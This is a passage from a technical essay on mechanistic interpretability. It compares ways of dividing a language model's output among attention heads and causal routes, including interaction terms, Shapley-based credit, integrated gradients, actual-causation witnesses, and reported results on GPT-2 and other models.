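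In an attribution graph, everything downstream of a node is frozen and linear, so INT is zero for every node, even if it is large in the real model.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, arrive at the same kind of term from a practical problem. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the component's change by the gradient, which avoids rerunning the model for each component. They show that the leading error for component i is ½ δᵢᵀ Hᵢᵢ δᵢ, which involves only that component's own change. An exact patch includes this term, so it isn't an interaction. But when two components change together, their joint effect also contains δᵢᵀ Hᵢⱼ δⱼ, which no single patch from the same baseline measures. Zhang and Wang also find that the curvature responsible for the errors comes from the network downstream and was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of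 a neuron's own activation function.

Zhang and Wang say that the cross terms affect the total for a circuit but not the ranking of single components. This is true for a given direction of patching, but noising and denoising can still rank components differently, because each component's TIE and PIE differ by its INT.

### Interactions within a set

Circuit studies rarely stop at single components. They rank components one at a time and then keep or remove a whole set. For this case, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-interaction, xINT, for every subset of two or more components. Write Y(∅) for the output of the clean run and Y(A,B) for the output when we noise A and B together. For a pair,

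xINT(A,B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A,B) − Y(∅)

This is the amount by which A's TIE changes if B has already been noised, and the same with A and B exchanged. For three components, the cross-interaction is whatever remains of their joint effect after subtracting the three TIEs and the three pairwise terms. Larger sets continue the pattern, which gives the theorem

joint effect of noising a set = sum of the TIEs + sum of the xINTs of all subsets with two or more members

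Each TIE can then be split into PIE and INT. The toy models work out as

product example: 4 = (1 + 1) + (2 + 2) − 2

saturating example: 1 = (1 + 1) + (−1 − 1) + 1

where the brackets hold the PIEs and the INTs, and the last number is the cross-interaction. Its sign is opposite to that of INT here because A and B make up the whole model. The sum of the TIEs has counted one interaction twice, and xINT takes the extra copy away. In a larger model the two quantities needn't be related so simply, since INT measures a component's interaction with everything else and xINT its interaction with particular partners.

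The theorem is true of any function of a set of switches, so it isn't evidence that the cross-interactions in language models are large. It does establish how many there could be. A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 cross-interactions, one for each subset with at least two members. Three components have 4, one for each pair and one for the trio. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67,108,837. Measuring them all on a single prompt would take nearly eight days at a hundred runs a second.

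Testing every pair is manageable, since 26 heads form only 325 pairs, but it can miss an effect entirely. Suppose any one of three components is enough to produce the full effect, so that Y = min(1, A + B + C). Noising any one or two of them changes nothing, so all the TIEs and pairwise terms are zero, and the entire effect of 1 is in the three-way term.

Grouping reduces the number of terms. If we treat each of the seven classes of IOI heads as one unit, there are 120 cross-interactions instead of 67 million. If we compare the whole circuit with all the heads outside it, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues do themselves, there is one cross-interaction. But the terms no longer show interactions inside a group.

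### Adding up routes

The same theorem applies to routes, because rewriting the graph as a tree gives every route its own switch. In the earlier example where A also feeds B, the scores for switching off the three routes sum to 6, against a total effect of 4. The cross-interactions that make up the difference are:

| Routes switched off together | Joint effect | Sum of separate scores | Cross-interaction |
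|---|---|---|---|
| X → A → Y and X → B → Y | 3½ | 4½ | −1 |
| X → A → Y and X → A → B → Y | 3½ | 4½ | −1 |
| X → B → Y and X → A → B → Y | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 0, beyond the pairs |

The table shows that the effects of the two routes ending in B → Y add, while each interacts with the route that goes straight from A to the output. The three route scores alone would not have revealed this. The scores of the two routes through B can therefore be summed, but adding either one to the score of the direct route requires a correction.

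Dividing each score by the sum of the scores hides the problem without solving it. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* makes this point about earlier work by Albert and Nelson, who measured each path's effect from the same baseline and reported it as a proportion of the sum. When switched on from x', our three routes score 1, ½ and ½. These scores are 50%, 25% and 25% of their sum, but only 25%, 12½% and 12½% of the total effect of 4. The other half of the total effect is interaction, which the percentages of the sum leave out.

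A real model has too many routes for anyone to report every interaction between them. The routes through GPT-2 small's attention heads alone form more than 10²⁶ pairs. In practice, interactions can be reported separately only for a few routes, or for groups of routes chosen in advance.

### The objection to leaving a remainder

Someone who asks how much of an answer came through a certain head wants a single number, and may take "1, plus 2 that it shares with the rest of the model" as a refusal to give one. The shared part can also be the whole effect. In the clownfish example, reporting interactions separately would attribute none of the offspring to the males, none to the female and all of them to the interaction. A critic can fairly say that this restates the problem of attribution without solving it.

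Vaidyanathan and colleagues concede part of this. A truly modular description of a component would have to explain its interactions and control for them, and the only methods guaranteed to do so search through combinations of components, which is infeasible in current models. Following Ikram and VanderWeele, they reply that the remainder is useful as a diagnostic. A large INT indicates that a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the model and so may not hold on other prompts. A negative INT indicates that ranking components by noising may miss something important.

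The three interchangeable components, for example, all have a TIE of zero, so a ranking by noising would discard them. But each has a PIE of 1, and therefore an INT of −1. One extra patched run for each component is enough to detect an interaction, even though the tests on pairs found nothing. The INT doesn't identify which components substitute for which, so it narrows the combinatorial search but doesn't replace it.

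An INT of zero is less informative because interactions can cancel out. If Y = A + B + C + AB − AC, and all three components go from 0 to 1, A has a PIE of 1, a TIE of 1 and an INT of 0, even though B increases A's effect and C reduces it by the same amount. Averaging over prompts can also hide interactions that are positive on some prompts and negative on others.

INT also depends on how the researcher divides up the model. If A and B are merged into one component, the product example has a PIE of 4 and no interaction, because no route bypasses that component. A report of INT therefore has to specify the components used.

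Still, the reply seems right about the main point. Deciding whether to delete a head requires the TIE, which includes the interaction, and finding what the head would restore by itself requires the PIE. When the two differ, there is no single answer to how much of the effect came through the head without a rule for dividing the difference. Reporting the PIE, the PDE and INT lets readers recover both values and apply whichever rule they prefer.

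## The view that interactions should be divided among routes by a rule

For the scores to add up to the total effect, they must include the interaction. Switching the components on one after another, as we did earlier with routes, gives credits that sum to the total but depend on the order. In the product example, switching on A and then B credits A with 1 and B with 3, and the reverse order swaps these credits. In the saturating example, whichever component comes first gets the full effect of 1 and the other gets 0. A and B have identical roles in both models, so the difference in their credits comes entirely from the order.

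The number of orders in which the routes can be switched on grows quickly with the number of mediators. With one mediator there are two routes, one through it and one around it, and two orders. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* works out the case with two mediators, the first of which affects the second. There are four routes, and the effect along each has eight versions, because each of the other three routes can be on or off. Choosing one version for each route gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums, but only 24 of these are decompositions of the total effect, one for each order of the four routes. Without the arrow between the mediators, there are three routes and six decompositions. With three mediators that each affect the later ones, there are eight routes and 8! = 40,320 orders.

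Grouping the routes reduces the number of possible orders. Steen and Vansteelandt mention models that divide the effect into only one more part than there are mediators, so three mediators give four parts, which can be ordered in 24 ways.

Sometimes the order hardly matters. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* also analyses data on 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk, to see how heavy drinking raises blood pressure. The mediators are body mass index and GGT, an enzyme that doctors use as a marker of liver damage. The total effect was 7.6 mmHg, and estimates of the part that went through GGT alone ranged only from 2.85 to 3.10 mmHg. All 24 decompositions looked similar because the evidence for interactions was weak.

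### Averaging over the orders

When the order does matter, the usual answer is to average over all of them. The result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. If v(S) is the output with only the components in the set S switched on, component i's share is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

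Here n is the number of components, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula therefore averages i's effect over the sets of each size, then averages those results over the sizes.

The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares sum to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the output gets nothing, and the shares for the sum of two outputs are the sums of the shares for each. With two components, each one's share is the average of its PIE and its TIE, which equals its PIE plus half the interaction. A and B get (1 + 3)/2 = 2 each in the product example and (1 + 0)/2 = ½ each in the saturating example.

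Routes can also have shares. In the earlier example where A also feeds B, averaging over all six orders gives 2 to X → A → Y and 1 to each of the other two routes, for a total of 4. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* proposes summarizing its 24 decompositions with the same average, although it derives the weights by counting how often each version of an effect occurs.

Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, give an example that favours dividing the interaction into shares over reporting it separately. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and if at least ten of them overfish, all the fish die. All hundred overfish. Each fisherman's PIE is zero because he would have done no harm by overfishing alone. His TIE is zero because the fish would still have died if only he had held back. The interaction is the difference between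 the two, so it is also zero. Reporting all three quantities for each fisherman would give three hundred zeros, while the Shapley value assigns each of them 1/100 of the loss.

### Credit for edges and routes

The plain Shapley value ignores how routes share edges. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) adapts it to causal graphs. The graphs in the paper connect features of a dataset, such as age and blood pressure, but the method works for any graph without cycles. The method proceeds depth-first, following each route to the output before going back to the last fork and taking another branch. Each route's credit is the change in output when the calculation reaches the end of that route, averaged over all possible orders of taking the branches. An edge's credit is the sum of the credits of the routes that use it.

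Wang, Wiens and Lundberg prove that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: for any cut that separates the inputs from the output, the credits of the edges crossing the cut sum to the total effect.
- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of outputs are the weighted sums of the credits.
- Dummy player: an edge that never changes the output gets no credit.
- Boundary consistency: an edge gets the same credit for every cut that it crosses.

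The last axiom is new, and an example with the same three routes shows why it is needed. Each node is now an OR gate, so B is on if X or A is on, and Y is on if A or B is on. Any one route is then enough, and whichever comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over all six orders gives each route ⅓, so the edge X → A, which carries two routes, gets ⅔, and X → B gets ⅓. But if we treat everything after X as a single black box, the two edges are interchangeable and should get ½ each. The credit outside the box therefore changes when we show more detail inside it. Depth-first orders prevent this by keeping the two routes through A together. The route X → B → Y comes first in half of these orders and gets ½, and the routes through A get ¼ each.

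Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, developed a similar method called the recursive Shapley value, which starts at the input and divides the credit at each fork. For the earlier nonlinear example, with B = ½X + ½A and Y = A + B + 2AB, it works as follows:

1. X receives the whole effect of 4.
2. Switching on only the edge X → A raises Y to 2½, and switching on only X → B raises it to ½. Averaging over the two orders gives 3 to X → A and 1 to X → B.
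3. To divide A's 3, we repeat step 2 with some of A's outgoing edges cut. A would have received 1½ if only A → Y worked, ½ if only A → B worked, and nothing if neither did. The Shapley values are 2 for A → Y and 1 for A → B.
4. B receives 1 from X and 1 from A, and passes on 2 to Y.

Shapley Flow gives the same credits here. In both methods the credit entering an intermediate node equals the credit leaving it, so neither method counts the same effect repeatedly along a long chain. In linear models the recursive method also reproduces Wright's path coefficients.

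Singal and colleagues prove that their method, too, is the only one that satisfies its axioms, which include conservation of flow and zero credit for a redundant edge. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, propose a third method, DAG-SHAP, and describe it as the only one that satisfies a different set of four properties. They object that the two earlier methods give an intermediate variable no credit for variation that its causes don't explain. This objection matters for data about people, although Wang, Wiens and Lundberg already attach a separate noise variable to each node in their experiments. It matters little for a neural network, because the input determines every component's value.

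A uniqueness theorem shows that a rule follows from its axioms, so someone who rejects an axiom can reject the rule. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that choosing an attribution method amounts to choosing which axioms to keep. The choice matters in practice. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

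### Dividing an integrated gradient by route

Integrated gradients, the method that averages derivatives between x' and x, divides the total without switching anything fully on or off. It moves all the inputs from x' to x together in a straight line. Each input's credit is

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂Y/∂xᵢ dα

where the derivative is taken a fraction α of the way along the line. In the toy models we can treat A and B as the inputs, so that both equal α. In the product example, the slope with respect to A is 1 + 2B = 1 + 2α, which averages 2. In the saturating example, the slope is 1 until A + B reaches 1, halfway along, and 0 after that, so the average is ½. B's credits are the same. Integrated gradients therefore agrees with the Shapley value on both examples, giving 2 + 2 and ½ + ½.

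The Shapley value and integrated gradients are closely related. If we plot A against B, switching on A and then B follows two sides of a square, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. The credits sum to the total along any path between the two corners. But the two rules agree here only because the examples are symmetrical. If Y = A²B, with A and B again going from 0 to 1, the Shapley value gives ½ to each, and integrated gradients gives ⅔ to A and ⅓ to B.

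The chain rule lets us divide an integrated gradient by route. At any point on the line, the slope of the output with respect to the input is a sum over routes, and each route contributes the product of the slopes along its edges. This is Wright's product rule applied to a very small step, over which a smooth model is almost linear. Integrating each product separately gives

credit of a route = (x − x') × ∫₀¹ (product of the slopes along the route) dα

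In the example where A also feeds B, both components equal α along the line, and the slope of Y with respect to either is 1 + 2α. The route X → A → Y gets ∫(1 + 2α)dα = 2. The other two routes each contain a slope of ½ and get 1, so the credits again match the Shapley values. We have to multiply the slopes along a route before averaging. If A = X² and Y = A², the slopes are 2α and 2α², and their product averages 1, which is the correct total. Averaging the slopes first gives 1 and ⅔, whose product is only ⅔.

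Researchers divided gradients and similar scores by route before attribution graphs existed. In 2020 Lu and colleagues did so for paths through the gates of a recurrent language model, to find out how it makes a verb agree with its subject. Schnake and colleagues scored "relevant walks" in graph neural networks, which pass information between neighbouring nodes. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one for each layer. An integrated gradient needs no frozen quantities, unlike the products in an attribution graph, so its routes can also run through attention patterns.

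The most recent version is *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which works with gene expression. A protein called a transcription factor may control a gene that a model uses for its prediction. Ordinary integrated gradients credits the gene, because the model uses it directly, and can miss the transcription factor. Causal Integrated Gradients adds a causal graph of the input features and trains a small auxiliary model to predict each feature from its causes. The chain rule then splits a feature's credit into a direct part and an indirect part that goes through the features it influences. The method deliberately gives up the dummy axiom, since a feature that the model never uses can now receive credit.

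The basic formula follows indirect effects for only one step. Applied to X, A and B in the last example, it produces the same amounts, 2, 1 and 1, but credits the route X → A → B → Y to A instead of X. If the model used only the last feature in a chain of three, the first would get no credit, even if it had caused all the variation. Michiels and colleagues extend the formula to longer routes. Their graph connects input features, not a network's internal components, but the same calculation would apply to either.

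Gradient methods take less computation than methods based on Shapley values. Integrated gradients needs one backward pass for each step along the line, and Michiels and colleagues report runtimes of minutes instead of hours. Shapley Flow takes far more computation, because a single depth-first ordering visits every route, and GPT-2 small has trillions of routes. Even for a graph of a health survey with 18 measurements per person, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg sampled 10,000 orderings instead of computing the exact average.

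### What a share predicts

A's share is midway between its PIE and its TIE, so in both toy models it equals neither patch's result. The shares are also the same in the product example as in the purely additive model Y = 2A + 2B, with 2 each for A and B, even though removing A from the clean run lowers the output by 3 in the product example and by 2 in the additive model. In the earlier example Y = A + B − 2AB, A's share is 0 under both rules, although switching A always changes the output.

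One can still describe an experiment whose average result is the Shapley value. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* gives such an interpretation for one mediator but offers no similarly intuitive one for two or more. In a network, where we can set each component separately, we could draw a number t at random between 0 and 1, switch on each of the other components with probability t, and measure the effect of switching on A. The average of this effect over repeated draws is A's Shapley value. But it describes a model running on a random mixture of activations from two prompts, which is rarely what anyone wants to know about.

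Tests of these methods have mostly avoided the difficulty of dividing interactions. Shapley Flow recovers direct and indirect effects without error when every relationship is linear, but in that case all orders give the same answer. In the synthetic benchmark for Causal Integrated Gradients, the model being explained is a linear regression, which has no interactions between its inputs to divide. Michiels and colleagues also compare only the features' ranking with the true causal effects, because effects, unlike shares, need not add up to the total.

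### Whether the order should be averaged away

Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, object to averaging itself. They study how much of an outcome's variation across a population each cause explains, which also depends on the order in which one considers the causes. In one of their examples, whether patients get timely treatment may depend on their social group, health and hospital. If group comes first, its share includes differences that arise because some groups are in worse health. If health comes first, the share for group includes only differences between equally ill patients. Someone investigating discrimination might want either figure, but an average of the two would measure neither quantity. Saarela and Karvanen therefore treat the order as part of the quantity's definition.

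A network's layers provide a partial order, with earlier components first. But Sun and colleagues object that always putting causes before their effects gives a cause no credit for its interactions with what comes later. The layers also don't determine the order of heads within the same layer. For variables in parallel, Saarela and Karvanen prefer to combine those with a common role into one unit, which keeps the interactions between them inside that unit. This would suit the three name movers in the IOI circuit, which all copy the same name, but it doesn't help someone who wants to compare the components with each other.

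In reply to the complaint about prediction, Singal and Michailidis agree that interactions matter to someone deciding in advance whether to intervene. Their own aim is to divide up an effect that has already happened, as a court might divide the damages for the dead fish. They present their axioms as one way to make such a division fair and accept that other axioms may suit other cases.

This answers the objection, but it gives up any claim that a share is the effect of changing one component. It also makes the case for equal division weaker for networks than for fishermen. People can demand that a court treat them alike, but giving an attention head 1 instead of 2 is not unfair to anyone, so equal division among heads has to be justified by its convenience.

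## The view that a component can matter even if removing it changes nothing

A rule that divides credit equally ignores which component produced the output on a given prompt. Philosophers who study actual causation ask what caused a particular outcome, rather than what tends to cause outcomes of that kind. In their standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was.

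Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's can hit it. Almost everyone says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't, but Billy's rock would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the legal but-for test, which counts an event as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Noising a single component is the same test, so it would give Suzy's throw a score of zero. The Shapley value does no better, because it gives each child half the credit when either throw alone is enough to break the bottle.

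### Holding the backup fixed

Philosophers call this preemption: one cause acts and keeps a backup from acting. In a network, component A might do a job that component B takes over only when A is off:

B = 1 − A

Y = max(A, B)

On the clean input A is 1, so B is 0 and Y is 1. If we set A to 0, B rises to 1 and Y stays at 1, so A's TIE is 0. If we set A to 0 and also hold B at 0, its value on the clean input, Y falls from 1 to 0. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses these equations for a version of the story in which Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't.

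Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, builds a general definition on this idea. The values of a set of variables M are an actual cause of an outcome if

- M really had those values and the outcome really happened,
- for some other values of M, and some set W of other variables held at their actual values, the outcome would not have happened, and
- no smaller part of M meets these conditions.

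Later papers call the variables in W "witnesses". For the bottle, the witness is whether Billy's rock hits it. Billy's rock didn't hit, so if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. The same argument doesn't work for Billy, because Suzy's rock did hit.

The original version of the definition allowed W to be set to values it never actually took, which gave strange results. Suppose one man loads a gun for another, who doesn't fire it, while a third man shoots a prisoner dead. Loading the unfired gun could count as a cause of the death, because W could be set so that the second man fired and the third didn't.

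Holding B fixed means that the change in A reaches Y by the direct edge but not through B. The result is a path-specific effect. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, make this connection when they defend the practice: fixing the variables off a path is how one models causality along it. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, had already defined causes this way. A route is active if changing its first variable changes its last while every intermediate variable off the route keeps its actual value, and a cause is anything with an active route to the effect. In the backup model, the two routes from A have these scores:

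| Route | Gained by switching it on, from A = 0 | Lost by switching it off, from A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A → Y | 0 | 1 |
| A → B → Y | −1 | 0 |

The theory of actual causation therefore uses path-specific effects and adds only a rule for which of them count. A is a cause if, for at least one choice of witnesses, changing A has an effect while the witnesses are all held at their actual values.

### Causes that hide one another

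Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that interpretability researchers have adopted the but-for test without allowing for its known failures. One is overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each is enough alone to produce the effect. The rocks would be an example if both hit the bottle at the same moment. The saturating example is another case, since noising only A or only B leaves the output at 1.

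Holding B at its actual value of 1 doesn't show that A matters, because the output stays at 1 whatever A does. Under Halpern's definition, A and B are a cause together, but neither is a cause alone. Under Hitchcock's definition, no route from the input to the output is active, even though changing the input takes the output from 1 to 0. Halpern uses an example of this form to argue against definitions that consider one route at a time.

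In the case of the hundred fishermen, each cause under the definition has 91 members, because the fish survive only if at most nine people overfish, so any 91 fishermen would have had to hold back. Chockler and Halpern proposed grading the members of such a group by their degree of responsibility, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives as 1/(k + 1). Here k is the number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. Each fisherman gets 1/91, close to the Shapley value of 1/100, but these degrees don't sum to the total.

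Whether a component counts as a cause by itself can depend on how much detail the graph shows. In the saturating example, Y = P − Q, where P is 2 and Q is 1 on the clean input. If we hold Q at 1 and set A to 0, P falls to 1 and Y falls to 0. With Q as a witness, A is now a cause by itself, and so is B. Halpern finds the same effect when he adds variables to an example about a forest fire. He considers this a strength, since including the mechanism suggests that we care about it. This defence is less convincing for networks, where researchers often choose heads or neurons as components for convenience.

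Mueller recommends switching components on as well as off, which amounts to patching in both directions. Denoising can find both inputs of an OR gate. It can also find a component that has a perfect backup, provided the backup depends on the clean input, as GPT-2's backup heads depend on the name. Suppose A's backup is B = X(1 − A), where X is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual one. The counterfactual output is then 0, and denoising A raises it to 1. But B is 0 on both inputs, so patching B alone does nothing in either direction. We find B only by removing A first, which is how Wang and colleagues came across the backup heads.

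Mueller says that ordinary ablation would find the primary component and miss only the backup, but it misses both if the backup fully compensates for the primary component's removal. Mueller also acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although backup heads were a known case of preemption. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add, so removing any one of them has some effect.

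### Chains of edges that transmit nothing

Mueller also warns that C may not depend on A even when B depends on A and C depends on B. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

We can put numbers on the saturating example by adding a node for the sum, H = A + B, and setting Y = min(1, H). A and B are both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the counterfactual input.

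- Noising A lowers H from 2 to 1.
- Noising H lowers it from 2 to 0, and Y from 1 to 0.
- Noising A leaves Y at 1.

Switching off the route A → H → Y has no effect on Y, because Y doesn't change until H falls below 1, and A alone can't lower H that far. A researcher who tested each edge by its effect on the next node would still count A → H → Y as a route. A accounts for half the change in H, and H accounts for the whole change in Y, so multiplying these shares would assign the route ½ of the change in Y.

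Two consecutive edges can also each show an effect when the path through them has none, because the researcher tested them with different contrasts. In Halpern's example from *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* (2016), a dog bites a bomber's right hand, so he presses the button with his left. Let P be 0 for no press, 1 for the right hand and 2 for the left. The bite changes P from 1 to 2, but the explosion depends only on whether P is above 0, so the bite makes no difference to it. The same mismatch can occur when a researcher tests one edge with a counterfactual prompt and the next with zero ablation.

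Mueller advises reading each edge as a purely local relationship. Drawing on Halpern's work, Mueller argues that we can safely infer from a chain of edges that the first component affects the last if the first can set the middle one to every value it could take and every path from the first to the last goes through the middle one. Both conditions are unlikely to hold in a transformer, because many components influence each activation and the residual stream lets information bypass the middle component. Path patching doesn't rely on these conditions, because it measures a complete route's effect on the output.

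If one instead keeps only components that affect the output, the graph may not explain where they come from. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small research model. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature for succession that had no incoming edges. Mueller took this feature's activation as the outcome and found the missing steps. Features for particular numbers fed features for sequences of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. The search also found features for citation markers, which may reflect the dataset more than how the model counts.

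Hall responded by distinguishing two kinds of causation, production and dependence. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but the shattering didn't depend on it. According to *Causes and Explanations*, Hall holds that production is transitive and dependence is not. One could therefore say that A helped produce Y through H. This may be a fair description of what happened, but we can't infer from it what removing A would do.

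### Averaging over witnesses

Exhaustive search for witnesses is feasible only in small graphs. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that lists every actual cause of an outcome and shows that it is practical for up to 15 nodes. A head in the tenth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 24 heads downstream, which gives about 17 million possible sets of witnesses.

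Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with an average. They draw sets of witnesses at random and measure how large the effect is on average, instead of looking for one set that reveals it. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this to language models. They draw a set of components M to patch and a set W of components downstream of M to pin at their starting values. For noising, the effect of M with these witnesses is

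TIE(M; W) = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x'), W(x))

The witness-integrated set effect (WISE) is the average over many draws of M and W. There is also a denoising version, which fixes the witnesses at their values on x'.

In the backup model, if we always patch A and pin B in half the draws, A's average effect is ½. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge the main risk of averaging, which is that uninformative sets can swamp an informative one. If A had eight backups, each sufficient alone, and we pinned each independently with probability ½, all eight would be pinned in only one draw in 256, so A's average effect would be 1/256.

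On the IOI task, noising without witnesses gives the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. With witnesses, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The ranking with witnesses matches the accepted account of the circuit, but the circuit is not a clean case of preemption. A backup that did nothing until another component failed would score 0 when noised alone, so the backup heads must already contribute on ordinary prompts. The heads pinned as witnesses can also include the negative name movers, which may account for part of the increase in the name movers' score.

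### JuntaLearner

Averaging over enough random sets takes too many runs on a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. Each attention head has a trainable weight that determines how likely it is to enter a set. The method works as follows:

1. Draw several sets of k heads, favouring those with high weights, and draw witnesses downstream of each set.
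2. Noise each set with its witnesses pinned, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
3. Adjust the weights so that sets with large effects become more likely.
4. Repeat with smaller sets. For GPT-2 small, k goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.

Large sets can include a component together with its backups, and smaller sets help distinguish these members from one another. The final ranking comes from normalising and clipping the gradients recorded during training, then adding them up. A head's rank therefore does not estimate its WISE or any other path-specific effect.

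Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with five tasks for each, including IOI and two-digit addition. They took the highest-ranked heads as a circuit and measured its faithfulness, as MIB does, along with two other things. Removal is the share of the behaviour that disappears when they noise the circuit. Specificity is removal minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. These are the averages over all fifteen comparisons, with more weight on small circuits:

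| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Patching estimated from gradients (EAP) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

JuntaLearner's default version barely beats exact patching. All three default configurations pin no witnesses, so the comparison tests only the sampling of sets, not the idea from actual causation. The tuned version leads partly because its scores come from the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each task and measure. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage over exact patching is speed on the largest model, where it trained in about 15 minutes on the slowest task while exact patching took 97. JuntaLearner was slower on the two smaller models.

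To see what witnesses contribute, Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all their training runs. On GPT-2 and Llama, pinning every eligible witness lowered the removal, faithfulness and specificity scores, each by an estimated drop of only about half a standard deviation. On Qwen3, pinning lowered removal and faithfulness more clearly but seemed to improve specificity, and the most specific circuits on all five tasks came from configurations with witnesses.

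One likely reason for the drops is that pinning blocks other routes as well as backups. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit act through the name movers, so pinning the name movers at their clean values blocks most of the S-inhibition heads' effect. If every later head is pinned, only routes that bypass those heads can carry an effect.

The tests also favour methods that don't use witnesses, because every head outside the noised set can respond. In the backup model, a method with witnesses would correctly identify A as the component that produced the output, but noising A alone would score 0 for removal. The method would have to find B as well to score highly. The drops are therefore weak evidence against using witnesses to find which head produced the output.

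### A state that never occurs

When A is 0 and B is held at 0, the backup model is in a state that its own equations rule out. A critic can object that a score measured in that state describes a different model, one with a broken backup. Other patched runs can reach states that no prompt produces, but pinning B also suppresses the model's normal response to the patch.

The same problem comes up in Halpern's work. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote. The victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of the survival under the definition. Most people would disagree, since the antidote only countered a threat that it had brought about. Halpern solves this by excluding witnesses in which the situation is less normal than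 the actual one, such as one where the assassin adds the poison even without the antidote.

We can't tell from the equations alone which situations are abnormal. Let A be 1 if the boulder falls, which makes the hiker duck, and let B be 1 if the path stays clear. The hiker survives if they duck or the path is clear, so B = 1 − A and Y = max(A, B), as in the backup model. Setting A to 0 and holding B at 0 describes a boulder that never fell but blocks the path anyway. The hiker then doesn't duck and dies, so the boulder's fall counts as a cause of survival. We reject this conclusion because we know how boulders behave. Hitchcock similarly excludes variables whose values represent possibilities too remote to take seriously. Nobody has comparable knowledge about combinations of attention heads, and JuntaLearner draws its witnesses uniformly from those available.

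A defender can reply that every pinned value is one the model actually had on this prompt. Someone who wants to know which head copied the name on this run can reasonably ignore what another head would have done, just as Billy's readiness to break the bottle doesn't change the fact that Suzy broke it. But someone who plans to delete a head needs the TIE without witnesses, because the backup heads won't be pinned and can respond to the deletion.

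## How much interactions change the picture in real models

If interactions in language models were small, the choice among these methods would hardly matter. Noising and denoising would give a component nearly the same score, and the rule for dividing the interaction would barely affect the result.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this most directly, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They patched every attention head in both directions, using exact patching instead of gradient estimates, in three sizes of GPT-2 and in models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. For each task they averaged every head's PIE and TIE over the prompts and computed the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if both scores put the heads in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. The results for GPT-2 small were:

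| Task | Rank correlation of TIE and PIE |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, counterfactual with the names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| IOI, counterfactual with unrelated names | 0.509 |

On the last two tasks, the correlation was even lower in larger models, at 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL.

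Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the two prompts, since interactions shrink when the activations differ less. Similar wording is only a rough guide to how similar the activations are. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the counterfactual changes only the last two digits of the first year, yet the correlation is about as low as when every name in an IOI sentence changes.

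The correlation calculated from the published averages for IOI with unrelated names is only about 0.17 even among the 26 heads of the circuit. The low correlation over all 144 heads is therefore not just a result of small interactions reordering heads that hardly matter.

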